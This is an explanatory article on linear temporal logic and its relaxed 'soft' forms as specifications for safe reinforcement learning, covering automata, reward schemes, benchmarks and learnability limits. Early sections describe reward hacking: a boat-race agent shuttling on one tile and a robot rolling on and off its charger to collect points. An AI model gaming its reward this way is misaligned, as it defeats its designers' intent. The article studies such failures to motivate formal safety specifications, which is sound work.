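# Soft linear temporal logic as a specification language for verifiably safe reinforcement learning

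## What are temporal logic specifications, and what does "soft" mean?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about how a system behaves over time, such as "never enter the hazard zone" or "keep returning to the charger". The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Engineers have since used it to specify the behaviour of hardware, robots and, more recently, agents that learn by trial and error. "Soft LTL" is a loose name for versions of the logic, or ways of using it, that relax the all-or-nothing verdict, the treatment of time, the exact boundary of a zone, or the requirement to obey the rule at all. Researchers relax the logic mostly because exact rules are hard to learn from and sometimes impossible to satisfy together, but a relaxed rule may no longer guarantee what the exact rule did.

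### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent observes the result of each action and receives a numerical reward. It learns its behaviour by trial and error, shifting towards actions that bring more reward in the long run.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, a university lecture by Alechina and Logan, defines it as a tuple of six parts: a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

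A warehouse robot, for example, carries parcels between shelves. Its state might include its position, battery level and load, and its actions are moves. One part of the floor is a hazard zone, h, and one spot is the charger, c. If the wheels sometimes slip, the transition function might give "move left" a 0.95 probability of moving the robot left and a 0.05 probability of leaving it where it was.

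A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. For each state it gives a probability for every available action, and in current systems a neural network usually computes those probabilities. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the total, and one that arrives after 1,000 steps adds about 0.00004. When γ is below 1, discounting keeps an endless sum of bounded rewards finite. But it also means that the far future has little effect on the total, which causes problems for rules containing "never" or "forever".

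An agent can earn a hand-written reward in ways its designer never intended. Alechina and Logan give the example of a boat race from Leike and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which an agent steers a boat around a course marked with arrow tiles. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters a tile in the direction of the arrow and loses a little for moving the wrong way round. It learns to move back and forth on a single tile instead of sailing the course. Similarly, if our robot's designer gives it one point for each arrival at the charger, the robot can rack up points by repeatedly rolling on and off the charger. If the designer wants to forbid entering the hazard zone but only subtracts 10 points for it, a shortcut through the zone is still worthwhile whenever it saves more than 10 points' worth of time.

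Rewarding the agent only for completing the task removes the incentive to shuttle, but Alechina and Logan note that the agent then typically needs a very large number of trials or doesn't learn the task at all. Adjusting the reward until the agent seems to behave proves nothing about what it will do in untested situations. These are the main reasons for stating the requirement separately, in a language with an exact meaning.

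### How LTL works

An LTL formula is built from atomic propositions, which are basic facts that are true or false at each moment. The robot example needs only two, h for "the robot is in the hazard zone" and c for "the robot is at the charger". A labelling function maps each state of the MDP to the set of facts that hold in it. A run of the robot is a sequence of states, and applying the labelling function to each state gives a sequence of labels called the trace. A run that starts on open floor, reaches the charger and leaves again has a trace beginning ∅, {c}, ∅.

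Formulas combine atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and with four temporal operators:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

Formally, let λ be an infinite trace and λ[i..] the part of it from step i onwards, counting from 0. An atomic proposition p is true on λ if p belongs to the label at step 0. X φ is true on λ if φ is true on λ[1..]. F φ is true on λ if φ is true on λ[i..] for some i, and G φ is true if φ is true on λ[i..] for every i. φ U ψ is true on λ if, for some i, ψ is true on λ[i..] and φ is true on λ[j..] for every j < i. Only "next" and "until" are needed as basic temporal operators, since F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ is short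 for ¬F¬φ.

Exercises in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), show that order and nesting matter a lot. The trace {a}, {a}, {b}, {b}, … satisfies a U b, but {a}, ∅, {b}, {b}, … doesn't, because neither a nor b holds at the second step. On a trace that alternates for ever between {b} and ∅, GF b is true because b keeps coming back, but FG b is false because there is no point after which b stays true.

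The robot's two rules together are

G ¬h ∧ GF c

This formula is read as "always not h, and always eventually c". The GF c part means that at every step the robot is either at the charger or will visit it later, so over an infinite trace it visits the charger infinitely often. The formula sets no limit on the gaps between visits. A robot that charges after ten steps, then after a hundred more, then after a thousand more, and so on, satisfies GF c as long as its battery lasts through each gap.

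LTL can also express tasks in which the right action depends on the past. Goodall and colleagues describe a robot that must collect at least three items, then press a button once, and from then on keep out of a dangerous zone for ever. Their formula is, in slightly shortened notation,

(¬button U items≥3) ∧ F button ∧ G(button → XG(¬danger ∧ ¬button))

The robot may walk through the zone before the button press but not after it, so its position alone doesn't determine what it should do. A policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal for ordinary discounted reward, but LTL objectives can require the agent to remember something about the past. An automaton (a finite-state machine that reads the trace) can supply that memory.

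A formula has an exact meaning, but that meaning may still differ from what its author intended. Alechina and Logan write the intended boat race in LTL by requiring that whenever the boat touches the "up" tile, it must stay off that tile from the next step until it has reached the "right" tile, and so on around the course. The boat's trick of shuttling on one tile now violates the specification. But each clause applies only once the boat touches a particular tile, so a boat that never touches any tile satisfies all of them. The designer has to add something like F up to make the boat start.

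### Safety and liveness

The two halves of the robot's specification differ in what we can learn from a finite observation. In *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019) give the standard definition of a safety formula: every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a trace that satisfies the formula. G ¬h is a safety property because once the robot enters the hazard zone, nothing it does afterwards can satisfy the formula.

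A liveness property, by contrast, is one that no finite trace can violate, because every finite trace has a continuation that satisfies it. F c and GF c are liveness properties. A robot that has ignored the charger for a million steps could still go there next and keep going back. One visit is enough to confirm F c, but no finite trace can confirm or refute GF c.

The conjunction G ¬h ∧ GF c belongs to neither class. A robot that enters the hazard zone violates it at a definite step, but a robot can also violate it by avoiding both the hazard and the charger forever, and that violation is not visible at any step. Robot specifications are often mixed in this way. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, never enter the conference room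 while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once.

Designers who dislike this feature of liveness can use a deadline instead. "At least one charger visit in every 500 consecutive steps" is a safety property, since any run that goes 500 steps without a visit has a bad prefix. The deadline is stricter than GF c, and the designer has to choose the number of steps.

### When the trace ends

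LTL defines truth on infinite traces, but a training episode ends. Bauer and Haslum's *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* describes the same mismatch in automated planning, where a finite plan produces a finite trace. A common fix is to treat the last state as repeating forever. The alternative is LTLf, which keeps the syntax of LTL but defines truth directly on finite traces.

The last step of a finite trace has no next step, so X φ ("next φ") is false there for any φ. This makes ¬X φ true and X ¬φ false at the last step, although the two are equivalent in ordinary LTL. Fleuriot's University of Edinburgh lecture notes, *Linear Temporal Logic II*, address this with a "weak next" operator, which is true when there is no next step. The negation of X φ is then "weak next ¬φ", and most of the usual equivalences hold again.

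The meaning of "keep returning" changes more. On a finite trace, GF c requires F c to hold even at the last step, where no later steps remain, so c itself must hold there. GF c therefore means only that the trace ends at the charger. A robot that stays away until the final step of its shift satisfies it. Extending the trace by repeating its last state forever gives the same result. G ¬h keeps its meaning, restricted to the episode. Anyone who trains in finite episodes against a recurrence rule therefore has to rewrite the rule, for instance with the 500-step deadline, or accept that the agent is learning something else.

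### What "verifiably safe" requires

Goodall and colleagues state the problem as finding an optimal policy π such that π ⊨ φ, where φ is the safety specification and ⊨ stands for some formal notion of satisfaction. Calling a policy verifiably safe requires a formal specification, a model of the world or at least explicit assumptions about it, and a check that the policy meets the specification under those assumptions.

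A specification must state what counts as satisfying it. In a random environment, a policy can produce many traces, and the specification may require that all of them satisfy φ, that they do so with probability 1, or that they do so with some lower probability. Sometimes no policy can reach probability 1. In one small MDP in the tutorial, the rule is G(a → X b), the initial state has label {a, b}, and the first action leads with probability 0.3 to a state without b. The best possible policy satisfies the rule with probability 0.7.

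The strength of a guarantee depends on its assumptions. In Goodall and colleagues' account, exact knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics can support hard guarantees, and known transition probabilities can support concrete probabilistic ones. A simplified model that overestimates danger gives worst-case guarantees. A model learned from data gives a weaker guarantee, either a high-confidence bound or a figure calibrated by experiment. If the warehouse floor is more slippery than it is in the model, a correct proof about the model doesn't protect the robot. The labelling function is also an assumption, because a proof of G ¬h applies only to the region labelled h.

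Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification, which aims to prove that a specification holds for all executions, from falsification, which searches for a counterexample. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but finding none doesn't guarantee that none exist. Most of what people informally call testing is falsification.

It also matters when the guarantee applies. A learning agent explores by trying actions whose consequences it doesn't yet know, including dangerous ones. This is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a warehouse floor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* observes that algorithms that maximise reward aren't necessarily safe during learning or execution. It proposes a shield, which monitors the agent's actions and corrects those that would violate the specification.

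Safety during training and safety of the finished policy do not imply each other. A robot may drive through the hazard zone thousands of times in simulation and still end up with a policy that passes verification. Conversely, a robot whose shield blocked every dangerous move during training may never have learned to avoid those moves itself, and could be unsafe without the shield.

### The senses of "soft"

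Exact formulas are good specifications, but it is hard to train a neural network on them. G ¬h is false for a robot that clips the edge of the hazard zone for one step, and equally false for a robot that parks in the middle of it. Neural networks learn by making small adjustments in the direction that reduces an error, and a value of "false" doesn't indicate that direction. Fleuriot's lecture notes motivate a soft semantics for LTLf on these grounds. Because the Boolean semantics isn't "learning"-friendly, he wants a differentiable function that measures how much a trace violates a constraint, so that training can reduce the violation.

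That is one motive among several, and the word "soft" has at least four main uses in this literature:

- Graded truth: a formula receives a number on each trace in place of true or false, as in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), where a positive number implies that the trace satisfies the formula and a negative one that it violates it.
- Time that fades: "eventually c" is worth less the longer the robot takes to reach the charger, an idea that Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, build into the logic itself.
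- Smoothed labels and operators: gradual transitions replace the sharp steps in the labelling function or in the logical operators, as with the probabilistic "soft" labels of *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025).
- Rules that may be broken at a cost: the formula stays exact, but the agent may violate it where the task is otherwise infeasible, as Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints*, propose.

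These relaxations can occur separately or together, as in Fleuriot's semantics, which has both graded truth and smoothed operators. They have different consequences for safety. A graded score may leave the original rule fully in force, provided that a good score implies that the rule holds. Allowing the rule to be broken for a penalty removes that guarantee by design.

Usage isn't settled, and there seems to be no standard logic called "soft LTL". The closest definition is Fleuriot's "soft LTLf semantics", a new way of evaluating LTLf formulas that leaves their syntax unchanged. It assigns each formula a real number on each finite trace, with 0 for "satisfied" and larger values for worse violations. A smooth approximation of the maximum replaces "and", because a conjunction is as badly violated as its worst part, and a smooth approximation of the minimum replaces "or". A parameter γ, unrelated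 to the discount factor, controls the smoothing. Fleuriot states a formally proved soundness theorem: as γ shrinks to 0, the value tends to 0 exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. He also warns that this simple version would be "excruciatingly slow" in practice. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025), which Fleuriot co-wrote, develops a version that works with the machine-learning library PyTorch.

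The closest published name to "soft linear temporal logic" is "Soft Metric Temporal Logic", which is a different logic. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) introduces it to describe what trained agents do. An agent that performs an action a 95% of the time still fails G(a), so the paper adds soft operators to accommodate such agents. This tolerance is sensible for summarising behaviour but would be alarming in a safety rule, because a robot that stays out of the hazard zone for 95% of 1,000 steps spends 50 steps inside it.

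In other work, "soft" describes the requirement rather than the logic. The "soft specifications" of Dimitrova and colleagues are ordinary LTL formulas that a controller should violate as little as possible while satisfying a set of hard ones, and *What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (2020) uses the phrase in much the same way. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises reward while keeping an expected cost under a budget. Goodall and colleagues call such constraints soft because they limit the average cost rather than the cost of every run. For example, a budget of 0.01 expected hazard entries per run allows one run in a hundred to enter the hazard zone.

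*LTL-Transfer* (2022) uses "hard" and "soft" for two kinds of ordering constraint, both of which are written in exact LTL and must be satisfied. A "hard" order means that b must not happen before a, written ¬b U a. A "soft" order allows an early b as long as b also happens once a has held, written F(a ∧ F b). *Standpoint Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) uses SLTL, the obvious abbreviation for soft linear temporal logic, for a different logic that combines LTL with the differing points of view of several agents.

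The scores vary between papers as much as the names do. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, which uses signed scores, a score of 0.3 for "eventually c" means that the robot reached the charger. In Fleuriot's semantics, with the smoothing taken to its limit, the same score means that it didn't. In the discounted semantics of Almagor and colleagues, where values run from 0 to 1, it means that the robot got there late.

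## How does a formula become a reward?

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward after every action, but an LTL formula is either true or false of a whole infinite trace. The standard approach is to translate the formula into an automaton, run it alongside the agent, and give a reward when the automaton reaches particular states. Software can do the translation exactly, but choosing the reward is harder, and two early proposals turned out to be wrong.

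### From the formula to an automaton

Suppose the warehouse robot must keep returning to a packing station p as well as to the charger, which is written GF c ∧ GF p. When it is in the aisle between them, it should head for the one it did not visit last. Its position, battery level and load may not show which one that is, but an automaton can store this as one extra bit.

The automaton for the robot's original rule, G ¬h ∧ GF c, needs three states:

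- Waiting: the robot has never entered the hazard zone and isn't at the charger now. The automaton starts here.
- Charged: the robot has never entered the hazard zone and is at the charger now.
- Failed: the robot has entered the hazard zone at some point.

From "waiting" or "charged", a label containing h leads to "failed", a label containing c but not h leads to "charged", and an empty label leads to "waiting". From "failed", every label leads back to "failed".

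A trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton enters "charged" infinitely often. This is an example of Büchi acceptance, in which an automaton accepts a trace if its run visits at least one accepting state infinitely often. The condition covers both halves of the rule, because a robot that enters the hazard zone can never bring the automaton back to "charged", and a robot that ignores the charger leaves it in "waiting" for ever.

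More complicated tasks need more states. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) describes a farming robot that must repeatedly visit field a and then field c while never entering field b. Its automaton has four states: one before the visit to a, one between a and c, an accepting state for a completed round, and a trap for entering b. All these automata take exact labels as input. Variants that take probabilities instead belong with the smoothing methods discussed later.

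### Running the automaton alongside the robot

The product MDP pairs each state s of the world with each state q of the automaton. If an action moves the world from s to s′ with some probability, it moves the product from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the automaton's next state after reading the label of s′. (Some papers use the label of s instead, which delays the automaton by one step.)

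Suppose the robot goes from the aisle to the charger, back to the aisle, into the hazard zone, back to the aisle and to the charger again. The product states are (aisle, waiting), (charger, charged), (aisle, waiting), (hazard, failed), (aisle, failed) and (charger, failed). The robot stands on the same tile at both charger visits, but the product states differ, and only the first visit can earn a reward.

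In the product, the agent no longer needs a separate memory. If a policy looks only at the current product state and maximises the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often, it becomes a finite-memory policy in the original world that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) restates this result.

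The product can be much larger than the original MDP. In one example below, a 20-cell world and a 47-state automaton give a product of 940 states. But training code doesn't have to build the product. It can store the automaton's current state and update it from each new label, without knowing any transition probabilities.

### When the automaton has to guess

The robot's three-state automaton is deterministic, meaning that from each state, each label leads to exactly one next state. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express some LTL formulas, such as FG c, "eventually stay at the charger for ever". A nondeterministic automaton can express this formula. It starts in a state that allows any label, and at any moment it can jump to an accepting state that allows only labels containing c. It accepts a trace if at least one choice of when to jump lets it stay in the accepting state for ever.

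That definition allows the choice to depend on the entire future of the trace, which an agent in a random world doesn't know. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives a small counterexample, in which an automaton has to predict whether each next symbol will be a or b. For every trace some sequence of predictions is right, so the automaton accepts every trace, and the true probability of acceptance is 1. But if fair coin tosses produce the symbols, an agent predicting each symbol as it goes has probability 0 of staying right for ever, so training on that product would optimise the wrong quantity.

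Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if the two probabilities agree in every MDP. The usual choice is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), which has two parts. The second part is deterministic, contains all the accepting states, and has no transitions back to the first. In the LDBAs that these learning methods use, the only free choices are jumps from the first part to the second, made without reading a label. The product MDP makes each jump an extra action for the agent. For FG c, the robot can drive to the charger, settle there, and only then take the jump, so it needs no foresight. Not every LDBA is good for MDPs, but the standard translations from LTL produce ones that are.

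The jumps still make learning harder, because an agent that jumps too early can't undo it until the next episode. Hahn and colleagues also note that an LDBA built from an ordinary Büchi automaton can have a number of jumps exponential in that automaton's size. This isn't a problem for a verification tool, which works backwards from a known model, but a learner has to try the jumps. They propose "slim" automata with at most two successors for each state and label, and their experiments suggest that learning benefits from automata that give the agent fewer chances to make an irreversible mistake.

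### A reward with two discount factors

The obvious reward is 1 for each visit to an accepting state, with an ordinary discount factor. Xuan and colleagues list this among the early schemes that later work showed to be flawed. (Another, based on a different type of automaton, gave positive rewards for good states and negative ones for bad states.)

Suppose the warehouse robot can return to the charger in two ways. A safe loop takes 100 steps. A shuttle takes two steps but runs along the edge of the hazard zone, and the robot has a 1% chance of slipping in on each round trip. The loop satisfies G ¬h ∧ GF c with probability 1, but the shuttle satisfies it with probability 0, because a robot that repeats a 1% risk forever will eventually slip. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the discounted return from the charger is about 1.6 for the loop and 34 for the shuttle, so the agent learns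 to take the shuttle.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, fix this with two discount factors, γ for ordinary states and a smaller γ_B for accepting states:

- In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B, and the agent multiplies everything that comes later by γ_B.
- In any other state, the reward is 0, and the agent multiplies everything that comes later by γ.

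To see why this works, set γ to 1 for a moment, so that time between visits costs nothing. A run with b visits to accepting states then earns

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + … + γ_B^(b−1)) = 1 − γ_B^b

The total is exactly 1 if a run makes infinitely many visits, but for any fixed finite number of visits it shrinks towards 0 as γ_B approaches 1. With γ_B close to 1, the return on a run is therefore close to 1 if the run satisfies the formula and close to 0 otherwise, and the expected return is close to the probability of satisfaction.

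In the actual scheme γ stays below 1, so the gaps between visits do cost something. The theorem of Bozkurt and colleagues requires this cost to vanish faster than the discount on visits. As γ approaches 1, γ_B must also approach 1, but slowly enough that

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) → 0

Under that condition, the value of every policy from every state tends to the probability that the policy visits accepting states infinitely often. In the warehouse, the scheme gives these values from the charger:

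| Discount factors | Safe loop | Risky shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| γ_B = 0.9999, γ = 0.99999999 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True probability of satisfaction | 1 | 0 |

Even with the first pair, which Bozkurt and colleagues use in their experiments, the loop gets a higher value than the shuttle. But a policy that is certain to fail still gets a value of 0.50, which is a poor estimate of its probability of success. A designer therefore shouldn't use such a value as a safety figure without checking how close the discounts are to the limit.

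One corollary is that in a finite MDP there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every γ above it, the policy with the best return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The threshold in the proof depends on the smallest difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies. That difference isn't known in an unknown environment, which leads to the impossibility results in the next section.

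Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds in which the robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips sideways otherwise. They trained the robot for 100,000 episodes with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimated return for each action in each state. In the first world, the robot had to reach a safe cell and stay there without touching an unsafe one. The shortest route had a 0.2 chance of touching an unsafe cell, and the robot learned a different route that almost surely succeeds. In the second world, which resembles the warehouse example, a nursery robot must repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if the baby has woken. This is the task with 47 automaton states and 940 product states. The robot learned to cycle between the baby and the charger, with a detour to the adult when needed. Both worlds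 are small enough for a complete table of values, and Q-learning has convergence guarantees in that setting.

Many later papers simplify the scheme by setting γ to 1. Xuan and colleagues show that this can break the learning step. Algorithms such as Q-learning rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. In "failed", the reward is 0, the discount is 1 and the next state is again "failed", so the equation reduces to v = v, which any number solves. If training starts with a value of 2 for "failed", nothing corrects it, and driving into the hazard zone looks better than obeying the rule for ever, which is worth 1. Xuan and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if γ is below 1, or if γ equals 1 and the values are zero in every group of states that the agent can never leave and that contains no accepting state. In practice,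 a programmer who sets γ to 1 has to make sure that the values of those states start at zero and stay there.

### Several places to keep visiting

A rule such as GF c ∧ GF p naturally has one accepting set for the charger and another for the packing station. A generalised Büchi automaton can have several accepting sets, and it accepts a trace only if the run visits every set infinitely often. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) builds its method on the limit-deterministic version.

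Hasanbeig and colleagues base the reward on a list of the accepting sets that the agent still has to visit in the current round. Visiting a listed set earns a fixed positive reward and removes the set from the list. When the list is empty, it refills with every set except the one just visited. A robot that has charged gets no reward for leaving the charger and returning until it has been to the packing station. They say that the automaton's current state determines the list, so the agent doesn't need extra memory for it.

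They assume that the agent knows nothing about the transition probabilities and can restart from the initial state at the beginning of each episode. Restarts are essential when mistakes are irreversible, and are one reason such training usually happens in simulation. The main theorem, which resembles Bozkurt and colleagues' corollary, is that for some discount factor close enough to 1, the policy with the best return also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. If the discount is η at rewarded steps and 1 elsewhere, the maximum probability equals the optimal value multiplied by (1 − η) and divided by the size of the reward. Because the discount is exactly 1 at unrewarded steps, the warning from Xuan and colleagues applies, and they name this paper among those affected.

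The generalised construction can also produce a smaller automaton. For formulas of length n in which no "until" occurs inside an "always", Hasanbeig and colleagues give its size as 2^O(n), while deterministic Rabin automata, a common alternative, are doubly exponential. For LTL as a whole, both are doubly exponential in the worst case. A learner has to explore every combination of world state and automaton state, so a smaller automaton means less training.

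"Certified" in the title applies to the optimal policy. In a finite world, Q-learning converges to that policy under mild conditions. For continuous worlds, Hasanbeig and colleagues use one neural network per automaton state, and they say that guarantees of convergence to a true optimum are not well developed for such methods. A trained network may therefore fall an unknown amount short of the maximum probability of satisfying the formula, which may itself be below 1.

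### Why the reward is sparse

All these schemes give a reward only when the automaton reaches an accepting state. The farming robot receives nothing for reaching field a or for most of the way to field c. Until it completes a first round by luck, every policy it tries earns a return of zero. Entering the forbidden field also earns zero, so the agent can't yet learn from the reward that this is a mistake. The longer the sequence of subtasks, the less likely random exploration is to complete it.

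Bagatella and colleagues use the automaton to fill in the missing signal. Their method, DRL², optimistically assumes at first that the agent can move from any automaton state to each neighbouring one with equal probability in a single step. This gives every automaton state an estimated value before training begins. The agent then receives a bonus for moving to a more valuable automaton state and a penalty for moving to a less valuable one. During training, the method replaces the assumed probabilities with observed ones.

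For the warehouse automaton, with a discount of 0.99 at the accepting state and 1 elsewhere, this recipe gives initial values of about 1.98 for "charged", 0.99 for "waiting" and 0 for "failed". Entering the hazard zone from the aisle now brings an immediate penalty of 0.99, and reaching the charger brings a bonus of about 0.97. While the robot wanders the aisles, the automaton stays in "waiting" and the bonus is zero, so the method doesn't help the robot find the charger for the first time. It helps more with long sequences, where each completed stage produces a signal.

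Extra rewards could change which policy is best. DRL² avoids this by making each extra reward a difference in value between successive states. Bagatella and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal with these rewards is also optimal without them, provided that the policy's accumulated discount tends to zero. A policy that stops visiting accepting states does not meet this condition.

In grid worlds, DRL² found solutions where unaided exploration failed, and its advantage grew with the length of the corridor or the number of zones. Bagatella and colleagues also tested it on a simulated robotic arm, a four-legged robot and a running robot, where the results were noisier. DRL² was competitive on the easier tasks and tended to do better on those that needed more exploration. Other researchers instead reuse stored experience, as in cycle experience replay, which is discussed later.

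### Formulas the agent has not seen

The methods so far train one policy for one formula. If the warehouse manager closes another aisle, training has to start again. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a single policy that can take a new formula at run time.

One method breaks a formula into pairs of things to reach and things to avoid. For G ¬h ∧ GF c, the sequence is "reach c while avoiding h", repeated forever. The agent trains on random sequences of this kind rather than on formulas, starting with short ones. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. When a user supplies a formula, the software builds its LDBA, finds all paths that lead to a cycle through an accepting state, and turns each path into a reach-avoid sequence. The agent then follows the sequence with the highest estimated value, so if the formula allows either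 of two goals, it can choose the one that is safer to reach.

Jackermeier and Abate compare DeepLTL with two earlier methods. LTL2Action feeds the formula's syntax tree to a neural network, and GCRL-LTL searches the automaton for subgoals and completes them one at a time. On 16 complex formulas in three simulated worlds, DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of episodes, depending on the formula. LTL2Action ranged from 7% to 100% and GCRL-LTL from 0% to 100%. DeepLTL also completed more rounds than GCRL-LTL on all six "keep returning" tasks that they report. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) attributes part of LTL2Action's difficulty to its network having to learn what the temporal operators mean, which an automaton already encodes.

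DeepLTL discounts every time step because Jackermeier and Abate want an agent that finishes quickly, and they accept that it may not have the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. They also found that avoiding every unwanted automaton transition was too restrictive, so the agent avoids only those that would lower its estimated value by more than a chosen threshold. Whether it obeys "never h" therefore depends on a learned estimate and on that threshold.

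*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such methods generalise across 19 environment variants. Its main comparison covers a grid of letters, a floor with coloured zones, and a robotic arm. The comparison includes the three methods above, along with RAD-embeddings, which pre-trains a numerical representation of automata, and GenZ-LTL, which gives the policy only its current subgoal and treats things to avoid as hard constraints. The table gives success rates, first on formulas like those in training and then on unfamiliar ones, which typically involve more stages.

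| Method | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

LTL2Action almost stops working on unfamiliar formulas. DeepLTL loses about 13 percentage points in the letter and zone worlds but little on the arm. GenZ-LTL barely declines, but the benchmark team developed it in earlier work, so an independent replication would be useful.

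The benchmark also includes formulas with almost the same form as the warehouse rule, such as "keep visiting blue, keep visiting green, and never enter yellow or magenta". In the zone world, GCRL-LTL broke the "never" part in 46% of episodes, DeepLTL in 34% and GenZ-LTL in 4%. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to GenZ-LTL handling safety explicitly, while GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL rely on thresholds that are hard to set for every formula.

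Even a 4% violation rate is high for a rule that is supposed to hold forever, because each test episode is finite. If the risk were the same in every episode-length period, fewer than 2 robots in 100 would get through 100 periods without a violation.

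## Why can exact formulas not be learned with guarantees, and does softening time help?

Suppose that g means "the robot is on safe floor" and the rule is "always g". In one world the robot never slips, and in another it slips into the hazard zone with probability 0.001 at every step. The rule holds with probability 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, because there the robot will eventually slip. But a 500-step test in the second world has a 61% chance of showing no slip, in which case its record looks exactly like one from the first world.

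Even a longer test can miss a small enough slip probability. Only 5% of 3,000-step tests would contain no slips if the slip probability were 0.001, but 97% would if it were 0.00001, and the probability of satisfying the rule would still be 0. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) use a similar example to argue that LTL is "too unforgiving" for learning.

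Suppose the robot must choose between two aisles, one perfectly safe and the other with a tiny risk of slipping at every step. It obeys the rule with probability 1 if it always uses the safe aisle and with probability 0 if it always uses the other. But it can't tell which aisle is which until it has slipped at least once.

### Which formulas have a learning guarantee

The usual standard for a learning guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N sampled steps, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. Algorithms that meet this standard exist for ordinary discounted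 reward.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some number of steps H, the first H labels always settle whether a trace satisfies it. "Stay on safe floor for the next 100 steps" is finitary. G ¬h, F c and GF c are not, and neither is the robot's full rule. The deadline version, "at least one charger visit in every 500 consecutive steps", makes violations visible, but it still can't be learned with a guarantee because it applies forever and so isn't finitary.

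Finitary rules are learnable because a risk too small to detect has little effect over a fixed number of steps. For example, a slip probability of one in a million per step lowers the chance of getting through 100 steps by only about 0.0001.

The impossibility proof uses a pair of worlds much like the two aisles. A robot waits at a junction and must eventually reach the charger. In world 1, going left takes it to the charger with probability p and otherwise leaves it at the junction, while going right takes it into a dead end with probability p and otherwise leaves it at the junction. In world 2, left and right are swapped. The argument then has three steps:

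- Every policy leaves the junction sooner or later. The action it takes at that moment succeeds in exactly one of the two worlds, so its success probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1. The best policy in each world succeeds with probability 1, so for any ε below 1/2, no policy is within ε of the best in both.
- As long as no sample shows the robot leaving the junction, the data from the two worlds are identical. In at least one of the worlds, the algorithm then has at most an even chance of returning a good policy.
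- N samples show no departure with probability at least (1 − p)^N. The algorithm therefore fails in one of the worlds with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N.

Keeping that failure probability down to δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no N fixed in advance is enough.

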